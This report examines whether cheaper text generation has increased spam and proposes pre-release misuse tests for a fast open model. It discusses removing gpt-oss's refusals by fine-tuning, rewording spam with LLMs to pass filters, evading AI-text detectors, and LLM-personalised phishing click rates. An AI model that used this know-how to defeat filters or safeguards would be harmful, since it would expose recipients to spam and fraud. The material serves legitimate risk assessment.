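| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | Most of a site's prose generated | 20.9% |
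| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |

The many web pages from before ChatGPT lower the machine-written share of all pages. Suppose an archive has 1,000 human-written pages and gains 100 new ones a year, half of them machine-written. Machine-written pages make up 4.5 per cent of the archive after one year, 8.3 per cent after two and 11.5 per cent after three. The share among all pages keeps rising even though the share among new pages stays at half. Graphite's plateau and the continuing rise that Visokay and colleagues found can therefore both be right.

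In this example, the total rises more slowly each year, but Visokay and colleagues found that it was speeding up. The two differ partly because the AI share of new articles was still climbing in 2023 and 2024. Publishers may also have been adding pages faster or rewriting old ones with AI. The AI share of company and shop pages, which Graphite left out, might have caught up with that of articles.

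Counting sites instead of pages also changes the result. If a model wrote 5 of the 15 pages that He and Govindan examined on a site, they would probably classify the site as human-written, but a page count would count all five as machine-written. A page count gives a site with 20,000 articles far more weight than one with 20.

The estimates also depend on how detectors treat text that a model has edited. In a test on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent and Binoculars 34 per cent. If a business owner writes a page and has a model improve the English, that page could easily be counted in the 23.6 per cent, but probably not in the 20.9 per cent.

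Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10 per cent of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 per cent of English-only pages a month later, though both used Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out pages with very little of it, which excluded about two-fifths of what Common Crawl had captured. They calculate that without these steps the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages, so the steps account for much of the difference. The rest may come from Bestvater and colleagues' stricter threshold, which wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of old pages but probably also missed more AI text.

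### How much of it is spam

None of these figures measures spam itself. Hao and colleagues started with mail that Barracuda had already identified as unwanted and measured how much of it was machine-written. They didn't measure how much spam there was, or how much machine-written email is legitimate.

The web studies looked for the style of a language model, which is weak evidence of a page's purpose. If two shops used a model to write their pages, a detector would flag the one with 3,000 accurate product descriptions as readily as the one with 3,000 nearly identical pages for different towns. It would miss a page written by hand just to attract search traffic.

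The closest measure of what the machine-written sites are for comes from He and Govindan, who used a language model to sort 10,070 of them into categories. About 36 per cent offered a service, and many of these belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Another 29 per cent were editorial sites. Only 10 per cent were either affiliate sites, which earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something, or sites written to attract search traffic. Among sites that were not machine-written, the figure was 6 per cent.

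The 10 per cent figure is a poor estimate of spam, and the true proportion could be lower or much higher. Some affiliate sites publish honest reviews, while the 18 sites with invented authors look like scaled content abuse but are classified as editorial.

The web studies also miss much of the text that a spammer might post. Visokay and colleagues excluded short texts because detectors are unreliable on them, and Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login. Their estimate therefore doesn't cover individual comments, product reviews or posts on social networks. It also gives every page the same weight, regardless of how many people read it.

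A better estimate for the web would require people to judge the purpose of a random sample of pages, both human and machine-written, using evidence such as shared owners, near-identical copies and paid links. Repeating this every few months would show whether search spam was growing as a share of the web. To connect any growth with a particular release, researchers would also need to recognise that model's output. He and Govindan's test sites included none written by DiffusionGemma.

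## Whether cheaper generation has increased the volume of spam

Language models wrote about half of the spam that Barracuda caught in April 2025, but the available counts of spam email have not risen to match. By contrast, the number of new ebooks on Amazon has roughly tripled since 2022, and most of the added titles contain machine-written text. Cheaper tokens probably explain only a small part of either change, and nobody appears to have measured the effect of faster sampling on spam.

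### Replacement and growth

Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages a day, all written by people. Two years later, language models write half of all spam. That could have happened in two ways:

| | Written by people | Written by models | Total | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| After, if models replace human writers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After, if models only add messages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

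A detector would find that 50 per cent of spam is machine-written whether models had replaced half of the existing spam or added an equal amount to it, although recipients would get twice as much spam in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the messages. If people keep writing as much spam as before, a machine-written share of *s* means that the total has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 2.04 for the 51 per cent that Hao and colleagues found. If the total has grown by less, models have replaced some of the spam that people used to write.

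One spammer, the operator of AkiraBot, seems to have switched from a template to a language model. AkiraBot is a program that advertises a dubious search-ranking service through the contact forms and chat windows of small firms' websites. The advertising goes back to at least 2023. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025), the security researcher Delamotte said the spammer probably used more static text until September 2024, the date of the earliest versions that call a language model. The change may have increased the number of messages that got through, but there is no count from the earlier period for comparison.

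### Spam email since 2021

The security company Kaspersky publishes yearly figures on the mail and links its products check. The table combines NetSec.news' *46% of Emails in 2021 Were Spam* with Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2022*, *Spam and phishing in 2023*, *Spam and phishing in 2024* and *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The spam share for 2025 comes from a Kaspersky press release (2026).

| | Spam as a share of email | Malicious attachments blocked | Attempts to open phishing links blocked |
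|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 46% | over 148 million | about 250 million |
| 2022 | 48.63% | 166.2 million | 507.9 million |
| 2023 | 45.60% | 136.0 million | 709.6 million |
| 2024 | 47.27% | 125.5 million | 893.2 million |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 144.7 million | 554.0 million |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost all the email in the first two rows predates it. The spam share has since fluctuated with no upward trend, and the 2025 figure is the lowest of the five.

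This is hard to reconcile with a doubling of spam. If spam had grown 2.04-fold since 2022 while other email stayed the same, its share would have risen to about 66 per cent. With that much spam, the share could have fallen to 45 per cent only if other email had grown about 2.4-fold in three years, which seems unlikely. Barracuda and Kaspersky protect different customers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that language models have mostly replaced older ways of writing spam.

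The series can't rule out a smaller increase. If spam makes up 45 per cent of email and then grows by a tenth while other email stays constant, its share rises only to 47.4 per cent, a smaller change than the one between 2022 and 2023. The share doesn't change at all if spam and other email grow at the same rate. If spam goes from 45 messages out of 100 to 90 out of 200, it is still 45 per cent of email, but someone has to filter or delete twice as many spam messages. A count of email also misses spam that moves elsewhere, such as to messaging apps or the contact forms that AkiraBot uses.

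Kaspersky's absolute counts avoid the first two problems, but they cover only malicious attachments and phishing links, so they miss ordinary advertisements. Kaspersky blocked 15 per cent more malicious attachments in 2025 than in 2024, but still 13 per cent fewer than in 2022. Attempts to open phishing links had already doubled in 2022, according to Kaspersky's *The number of phishing attacks doubled to reach over 500 million*, so language models can't have caused that jump. The attempts kept rising until 2024 and then fell by 38 per cent. Their number depends on how many people click as well as how many messages criminals send, and both counts depend on how many people use Kaspersky's software.

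Other organisations' counts are inconclusive. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, puts the number of attacks at 3.8 million in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024. APWG also recorded 45 per cent fewer spam campaigns in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter, but said that email systems were stopping users from forwarding suspicious messages to it. The security company Trend Micro blocked nearly 57 million high-risk emails in 2024, up 27 per cent from 45 million in 2023, but its *Email Threat Landscape Report* says the increase may reflect better defences. Kaspersky's count of malicious attachments fell in the same year.

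### New books on Amazon

Amazon provides a much clearer count because its search page shows how many books came out in a given month. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) used that page to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books and classified a book as AI if the detector found any machine-written text. The monthly figures in the table come from NBER's summary of their work, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

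| | New ebooks per month | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to mid-2021 | 80,000 to 100,000 | close to 0 |
| Late 2022 | about 120,000 | close to 0 |
| 2023 | 140,000 to 150,000 | rising to 30% |
| Late 2025 | about 300,000 | over 60% |

Reimers and Waldfogel checked whether the AI books came on top of the human ones. If all growth since 2022 came from AI, the AI share in any month should be:

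(new books that month − monthly average in 2022) ÷ new books that month

The number of new books rose from an average of roughly 110,000 in 2022 to 300,000, so the increase accounts for 63 per cent of the new total. The detector classified a similar share of books as AI-written, so the AI books were almost entirely additional. Human authors published about as many books as before, and those who were active before 2023 published more. But in a large marketplace for stock images, which Reimers and Waldfogel mention for comparison, AI images sharply displaced other images.

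Most of the new books are not necessarily spam. Some are clearly mass-produced. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions a man with 445 AI-written books for sale on Amazon. Travel releases grew ninefold and may include many guides that nobody checked against the actual places. But Reimers and Waldfogel measured how much people used the books, mainly by the number of ratings, and didn't classify them by purpose. AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings than human ones, after adjusting for age and category. Most had hardly any readers, but a few did well enough that the researchers estimate AI books raised the total benefit to readers by about 7 per cent in 2025.

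Amazon responded in September 2023 by limiting how many books an author can upload, then three a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year. Monthly releases have doubled since then. A daily limit can stop one account from uploading hundreds of books at once, but it does little about many new authors who each publish a few. Amazon also requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell readers.

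The increase didn't appear in every count of new books. New ISBNs, the identification numbers that publishers and bookshops use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. American copyright registrations for books and similar works were about the same in 2024 as in 2020. Getting an ISBN or registering a copyright takes some effort or money, whereas anyone can publish an ebook on Amazon at almost no cost and without an editor's approval.

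This difference may also explain why books multiplied while spam email apparently didn't. Writing used to be most of the work of publishing an ebook, so a tool that writes removes the main obstacle. Email spammers could already reuse one text millions of times, but they still had to get it delivered. If so, new text generators will add the most spam to places that accept long, original texts for free and have few other checks.

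### Cheaper tokens and other explanations

The price of machine-written text has fallen, about 600-fold between 2020 and early 2025 by Du's count. But over the same years the text also got better, free chatbots made it easy to generate, writing tools became part of ordinary office software, and the income from search traffic and advertising changed.

The falling price of tokens seems to have had little to do with any increase in spam books. A book of 50,000 words is about 67,000 tokens. Du gives GPT-4's price in March 2023 as $30 per million tokens for reading text. At that rate the book would cost $2, though the actual cost would be somewhat higher because writing costs more than reading. By February 2025 a better model cost 10 cents per million tokens, so the same book would cost less than a cent. Hardly anyone would decide against publishing a book to save $2, and a patient author could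 already generate one with a free chatbot.

The large saving was in labour. A person who writes 500 words an hour needs 100 hours for the same book, and one online service now promises a finished book in under 30 minutes. This saving became possible when models could write long passages well enough to publish. Making those models 10 or 100 times cheaper to run then saved the author very little more. Replacing human work therefore increased the number of books, but the lower price per token probably didn't increase it much.

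Better text is also a plausible explanation for the change in email. In Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025), Hao says the main attractions of AI for attackers are cleaner English and a better chance of getting past filters. These advantages could make a campaign more profitable, and so encourage more spam, even if the price of tokens never changed. Built-in writing tools could instead raise the machine-written share without adding any messages, as when a spammer writes a message by hand and lets the mail program rephrase it.

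Changes in what publishers earn could hide the effect of cheaper generation on how much they publish. If Graphite is right that the number of new AI articles plateaued because they did poorly in search, that would be an example. But the plateau could also have occurred because everyone who wanted to use AI had already started.

The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. Prices began to fall faster in May 2024, and book releases grew faster through 2024 and 2025. But models also improved in those years, and the growth in book releases had already sped up in 2023.

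Faster computation can lower prices for customers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced new prices for two models from 30 July 2026, including $1.20 per million output tokens for the smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna. Willison (2026) describes this as an 80 per cent cut for Luna and 20 per cent for the larger model, Terra. He notes that OpenAI partly credits the cuts to another of its models, which found ways to keep the graphics processors from sitting idle. Whether such cuts lead to more spam depends on how buyers react.

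### How much more text people buy when it gets cheaper

Economists express this reaction as an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1 per cent change in price. With an elasticity of −1, halving the price doubles the quantity and leaves total spending unchanged. If the reaction is stronger, total spending rises as the price falls, which is known as the Jevons paradox. For spam, it doesn't matter much whether spending rises, because the volume of text can grow even when spending falls. At an elasticity of −0.5, halving the price would lead people to generate 41 per cent more text.

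In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how token use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models. Several companies often rent out the same open model there at different prices, so the researchers could hold model quality constant by comparing these companies day by day. A 1 per cent lower price was associated with 1.11 per cent more tokens.

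Much of that response comes from customers who switch between companies offering the same model, so the market as a whole must respond less. Demirer and colleagues therefore see little sign of a Jevons paradox in the short run. They add that firms may need more than a few weeks to find new uses for cheaper text, and that part of the response could come from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper companies. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall, but gives some evidence that people used very cheap, fast models for far more tasks.

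Temporary discounts in 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at large discounts, 60 and 90 per cent for most of that time. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of a third model, Sol, which launched the same day and kept its full price, rose only 1.1-fold.

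These increases look enormous because the two models started from almost nothing. Their combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. If customers had used every other model as much as before, total token use would have risen by about 8 per cent. OpenRouter says roughly three-quarters of the gain in share came from rival companies' models, although use of those models rose slightly. Some customers may have used the discounted models in place of others, and some may have generated text they would not otherwise have bought, but the shares alone can't show how much of each happened.

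Spammers would probably react less to cheaper text than these customers do, because text is only one of their costs. Suppose it costs $10 to generate a million different messages and $80 to deliver them, as in the earlier cost estimates. If the price of text halves, the total falls 5.6 per cent, from $90 to $85. A spammer who sends 1 per cent more messages for every 1 per cent saved would send about 6 per cent more. If each text goes to a thousand people, the text costs a cent per million messages, and halving its price would add fewer than one message for every 10,000 sent.

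People who write for search engines don't seem to look for the cheapest text. Demirer and colleagues compared types of work in late 2025 and found that customers paid relatively high prices for search engine optimisation, an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with 17 cents for translation. Many of the search optimisation customers run honest businesses, but they compete for the same rankings as spammers.

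Demirer and colleagues also studied speed, and theirs is the closest existing evidence on sampling. They found no clear relation between a company's throughput and the number of tokens it sold. But customers may still care about speed, because a company that attracts many requests gets slower as its machines fill up. Customers bought slightly less where they waited longer for the first token. That wait matters much less to a spammer who runs a program overnight than to someone watching a screen.

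### Which models spammers use

An open release can add to spam only if spammers use open models, or would start to. In the best-documented case, they used a closed one. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes a program that extracts text from a business's website, sends it to OpenAI's commercial service with a template, and gets back a message that mentions what the business does. The program used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model whose weights OpenAI has never published. According to log files, the program targeted more than 420,000 websites and posted messages on at least 80,000 of them.

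The text was probably one of the operator's smaller expenses. If each message took 1,000 tokens, mostly to read the website, 420,000 messages would have cost around $63 at the 15 cents per million tokens that Du lists for GPT-4o mini, or a little more because generated tokens have a higher price. The operator also used three CAPTCHA-solving services, a proxy network to disguise the messages' origin, and dozens of web domains. A free model would have saved a few dozen dollars without reducing these other costs.

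OpenAI disabled the account's key after SentinelLABS contacted the company, but by then the tool had been in use for months. The operator evidently didn't think the risk of losing the account justified the trouble of running a model privately, as one would expect if access to a model is easy to replace.

AkiraBot is a single case, though, and of a kind that investigators are more likely to find. The program contained OpenAI keys and the name of the model, and OpenAI could confirm the account. A spammer who runs Gemma 4 on a home computer and sends only the finished messages leaves no such evidence. There seems to be no survey of how many spammers use open models.

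The behaviour of ordinary customers is only weak evidence about spammers. Demirer and colleagues report that open models on OpenRouter cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet their share of tokens fell from 45 per cent in August 2025 to about 25 per cent in December. Most customers evidently want something other than the lowest price. Spammers have another reason to choose open models, which is that nobody can close their account. A crackdown by commercial services might push more of them to switch.

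Some spammers don't need a text generator. Kaspersky found fraudsters who put their message into the invitations that OpenAI lets customers send to colleagues, so the spam arrived from a genuine OpenAI address. They used OpenAI for delivery, and any template would have been enough for the text.

### A test of faster sampling

A large mail provider could use an event study to test whether cheaper generation has increased spam, comparing spam volume before and after a known date. It would need a date when bulk text suddenly became cheaper to generate and little else changed.

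The release of DiffusionGemma is an obvious event to study, but not an ideal one. The model is probably no cheaper than Gemma 4 for a spammer who generates hundreds of messages at once, so an unchanged volume of spam would be little evidence about the effect of a really cheap model. But if many spammers did adopt it, speed would be a likely reason, since its text is worse than Gemma 4's. A better event would be a new version of free server software that greatly increases the throughput of a popular open model, because only the cost of producing the text would change, not its quality.

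The provider should count spam messages per mailbox, so that the figure doesn't grow just because more people open accounts. The count should include messages the provider rejects before they reach the spam folder. It should cover at least three months before the event and six months after, because spammers may take time to adopt a new tool.

Estimating the effect also requires a comparison group, as OpenRouter had with Sol, because spam rises and falls for many other reasons. Spam in a language that the model writes badly could serve as one. Suppose English spam rises from 100 to 130 messages per mailbox per month, while spam in the other language rises from 50 to 55. Dividing the English growth factor of 1.30 by the other language's 1.10 gives 1.18, so the faster model may have increased English spam by about 18 per cent. Spam from templates would be a worse comparison. If spammers switched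 from templates to the fast model, template spam would shrink, and the calculation would show growth even if the total amount of spam had not changed.

The provider would then have to find out how much of the spam came from its model. Researchers call this fingerprinting, and they do it by training a program to recognise the patterns of wording that distinguish one model's text from another's. *FDLLM* (2025) introduced a collection of 90,000 texts for this purpose, generated by 20 open and commercial models with the same prompts and settings. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), such programs can distinguish major model families such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, but rewriting the text or changing the sampling settings makes this harder.

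To identify DiffusionGemma's text, the provider's program must distinguish it from Gemma 4's as well as from that of other model families. The two may be very similar, because Google built DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4. Distinguishing them may still be possible, since *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* cites evidence that models trained on identical data can still develop recognisable differences. The provider should train its program on short advertisements and scam messages, including some from fine-tuned copies of the model. The provider can measure false alarms on spam from before the release, as Hao and colleagues did with email from before ChatGPT.

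For a new model, the two measurements together would distinguish the main possibilities:

| Spam traced to the new model | Total spam, relative to the comparison group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | Unchanged | Spammers ignored the model |
| Hardly any | Higher | Something else increased spam, or the fingerprint failed |
| A lot | Unchanged | The model replaced other ways of writing spam |
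| A lot | Higher | The model probably added to spam |

If the event is a software update, the provider would look for a rise in the existing model's share of spam after the update.

A single event may not be enough to detect a change in spam. Demirer and colleagues looked at total use of OpenRouter around the major releases of 2025 and saw no unusual jump, except after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast programming model. This fits the idea that fast models add to total use, but it is only one case, and it concerns programming. Spam is probably more erratic than demand from paying customers, since one criminal group can start or stop a huge campaign in a day. Suppose the measured change around an event typically varies by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 16 independent events would reduce that variation to 2.5 per cent, about low enough to detect a 5 per cent increase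 in spam.

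## Testing a model for spam misuse before release

The five researchers with the fast 3-billion-weight model could test it for spam misuse in a few weeks on hardware they already own. They would have to design most of the tests themselves, because the most thorough published pre-release tests of an open model cover much more serious risks.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained copies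 to do as well as possible at biology and at hacking exercises.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the copy with its refusals removed scored higher than human experts. Testing only the release version would have made its refusals look like a lack of knowledge.

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of biological, chemical or hacking ability. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

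Neither question is about spam. OpenAI reserves the "High" rating for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm, and junk advertising falls far below that. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk by test scores alone, though they acknowledged that other factors, such as how easily people can run a model, might matter. For a fast text generator, the first thing to measure is how easily people can run it.

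The researchers can still borrow the method of altering a copy of the model for the worst purpose, testing it, and comparing it with existing models. Wallace and colleagues admitted that they underestimated what attackers could already do because they did not fine-tune the rival open models. A spam test can easily include this step, since fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand advertisements takes only hours.

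### Six tests

The researchers should give every model the same few hundred requests for advertisements, reviews and web pages about invented products. Comparing the new model with no model at all would overstate how much it helps spammers, because they can already use Gemma 4. The researchers should also set their thresholds before they see any results.

| Test | Measure | Comparison | Result that would change the decision |
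|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable text per dollar | Usable messages per dollar on a gaming card, in the largest batches it can hold | The cheapest existing open model, fine-tuned in the same way | More than twice as many |
| Variety | Effective number of different messages among 10,000 | Gemma 4, and people given the same requests | Clearly more than any existing open model |
| Detectability | Share that detectors catch at a fixed false-alarm rate | Gemma 4's answers to the same requests | A much smaller share |
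| Spam filters | Share that a standard filter lets through | A template and Gemma 4, with identical sender details | A clearly larger share |
| Readers' response | Share of readers who find its message more convincing | Gemma 4's message, shown beside it | More than half |
| Compliance | Share of bulk requests refused, before and after fine-tuning | Existing open models | Refusals that survive fine-tuning, which would favour release |

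The first test uses a twofold threshold because, by the earlier cost estimates, a spammer who writes every email afresh would save less than 6 per cent even if the cost of generation halved.

### Acceptable text per dollar

Tokens per second is a poor measure of what a spammer gets, because some of the output is useless. A better one is:

acceptable messages per dollar = messages per hour × share acceptable ÷ cost per hour

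The share of generated messages that are usable can be low. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 phishing emails with ChatGPT and Llama to test a filter. They kept only 88 after reading them, partly because the models tended to avoid writing convincing scams.

To estimate the share, a person can read 500 randomly chosen messages from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark those that a sender could use unchanged. At 30 seconds each, this takes about four hours per model and gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

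The researchers also have to try several sampling settings, since anyone with the weights can change them. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) made a small public diffusion model's sampling slightly less random without changing its weights. An AI judge rated the quality of text from 64 refinement steps with the new settings at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.15 for text from 1,024 steps with the standard settings. A team that tested only the standard settings could greatly overestimate the computation needed to generate usable text.

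#### Benchmark gains that don't help a spammer

Developers of small diffusion models often report generative perplexity, which measures how surprising another language model finds the text. Lower is supposed to be better. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show why this can mislead:

generative perplexity = exp(distance from the reference model's writing + entropy)

Entropy here measures how varied the generated text is. If a developer lowers it by 0.3 without changing the text's distance from the reference, perplexity still falls by 26 per cent. Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, could reverse the ranking of three models while their entropies stayed in a normal range. They recommend comparing models over a range of temperatures.

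Amin and colleagues give an example of a better score that would not help a spammer. DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to generate text in few steps, had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than the older model they had adjusted. But their AI judge did not rate DiDi-Instruct's text higher in any of eight comparisons, and rated it less varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated fluent passages, which can lower perplexity because they are easy to predict. The models were small and wrote free-form web text, so the result may not apply to advertisements.

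### Variety across thousands of outputs

A spammer who wants different wordings gains little from a model that keeps producing the same good message. Scores for single outputs can't show whether a model repeats itself. Amin and colleagues prove that a generator with at most two different outputs can always achieve the best possible trade-off between any two such scores.

A judge reads eight outputs together and sorts them by content. The diversity score rises with the number of kinds and with how evenly the outputs are spread among them. Eight texts of one kind score 0, four each of two kinds score 3.3, and eight different kinds score 10. Unusable texts lower the score.

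Groups of eight are too small for a spam test. Suppose a model has only 100 different messages, all equally likely. About 75 per cent of groups of eight would contain no repeats and get full marks, but in a run of 10,000 each message would appear about 100 times. The researchers should instead compare random pairs from a large run and calculate:

effective number of messages = 1 ÷ chance that two random outputs match

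If one in 300 pairs of the model's messages matches, its output is as varied as that of a model that produces 300 different messages equally often. Software can pick out pairs with similar meaning, and a person can check a sample of them.

The result needs a human baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and found more than two clusters for each of 12 topics. It also objected that nobody had measured how much people repeat themselves when given the same request. A hundred people asked to advertise the same sunglasses would probably repeat one another too.

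The variety of a model's output also depends on the language. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that differences in variety between languages mostly matched differences in how well a model handled them. A test in English alone could therefore misjudge how varied a model's spam would be in Czech or Thai.

### Whether detectors recognise diffusion text

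Most detectors were developed for autoregressive models, and little published work covers how they handle diffusion text. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, to the autoregressive LLaMA 7B. Each model reworded 500 scientific abstracts and wrote 500 new ones from the papers' titles. Tarım and Onan then measured how well GPT-2 could predict the resulting text, because many detectors treat very predictable text as a sign of a machine.

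| Average perplexity | Human abstracts | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded abstracts | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| New abstracts from titles | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text closely resembles human writing and would often escape detectors. Only the first row supports this. In the second row, LLaDA's text is the most predictable of all, so a detector that looks for predictable text should catch it more easily than LLaMA's. LLaDA's sentence lengths also varied less than LLaMA's and were further from the human pattern.

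The reworded abstracts may have looked human only because LLaDA kept more of the human wording, as its higher overlap with the originals suggests. A spammer who asks for a new advertisement wants something closer to new text than to a rewording. Tarım and Onan ran no detectors and generated text without randomness, so their figures can't replace a test of the researchers' own model.

Results with other kinds of text are no substitute for testing on spam either. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from five open models. When the type of question stayed the same, one detector rated a machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a human one at least 97 per cent of the time. Another did little better than guessing when the questions came from a different collection, whichever model had answered them. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*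 (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained detectors got much worse outside the kind of text they had been trained on. Detectors can also be unreliable on text from a new generator. The two in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) missed very different shares of text from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, none of which had been in their training data.

The best commercial detectors do much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 per cent of fully machine-written documents and raised no false alarms. But if a detector that nobody has tried on diffusion text misses the new model's advertisements, the researchers can't tell whether the text is unusually human or the detector wasn't built for diffusion text. They should test several detectors on short advertisements, with each set to the same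 false-alarm rate on human-written ones, and then train a detector on the new model's output. If the trained detector succeeds, publishing samples for others to train on would solve much of the problem.

### Passage through spam filters

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) shows how to test a filter and how easily people can misread the result. Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin, a free filter, on a public collection of spam almost 20 years old. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword emails that the filter had caught, then ran the filter again. One set of emails kept its original headers, the lines that record details such as an email's route between servers. The other set kept only basic headers such as the sender, date and subject.

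| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails tested | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Caught before rewording | 1,457 | 189 |
| Reworded and tested again | 1,135 | 137 |
| Let through after rewording | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |

The headline result of 73.7 per cent rests on only 137 emails, because SpamAssassin with minimal headers missed 91 per cent of the spam before any rewording. Josten and Weis also give a figure of 95.8 per cent for the whole process, but 1,902 of the 2,003 emails behind that figure got through unaltered. With the original headers, which are closer to real conditions, rewording got fewer than one in ten of the caught emails past the filter. That was still far more than the 0.4 per cent that got through when suspicious words were simply replaced.

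Rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million. By the earlier estimate, Gemma 4 can now write a million short messages in batches for about $10.

Later results are mixed. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites work in which Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint all became substantially less accurate on reworded phishing emails. Filters that use language models seem harder to fool. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested such filters on text messages altered to deceive them. GPT-4 was right 98.7 to 99.7 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Mistral 7B was right 94.9 to 97 per cent of the time.

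In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested 11 filters and attributed the difficulty of stopping current phishing to believable pretexts combined with plausible sending servers and links that look harmless to a scanner. The wording of the emails may therefore not be what makes them hard to stop.

The researchers should run their filter test on a private machine and send nothing to outsiders. They should use recent spam and give every message the same headers, so that only the text differs. The useful result is the difference between how often the new model's messages get past the filter and how often Gemma 4's do, because any rewording might evade an old filter.

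### How readers respond

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the largest test on real recipients. The test was part of a German university's regular phishing training and covered 7,741 employees. Small open models used public information to write a personalized email to each of 3,310 employees. The others got either a personalized email written by a researcher or one of two generic emails.

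| Email | People | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Automatic personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 among people with public information online, though the comparison groups were small. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to about 600 such people. Averaged across those with little, some and a lot of public information, 6.8 per cent clicked on the generic email written by GPT-4o and 4.9 per cent on the one written by a human, compared with 10.4 per cent of similar people who received a personalised email. Personalisation almost tripled the click rate when the people who got a generic email mostly had no public information online, but they may differ from those who did.

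The two generic emails did about equally well, so fluent machine writing gave no clear advantage by itself. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when it compared generated emails with reported phishing. The generated emails were far more personal, and the researchers attributed the emails' advantage mainly to information from social media. How machines compare with skilled people is less clear. In the university study, the researcher's emails did much better than the models'. But KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people in a Brigham Young University study fell for AI-written scams more often than for human-written ones.

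The costs may be more informative for the release decision than the clicks. The models took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to prepare 4,010 emails, at a total cost of about $120, or 3 cents each. Writing the emails took only 11 of those hours, and sorting information and choosing a suitable sender took the rest. A model that wrote the emails four times as fast would have saved about eight hours, or $16 at the $2 an hour that Czybik and colleagues assumed. Criminals can already do all this with open models of 3 to 14 billion weights.

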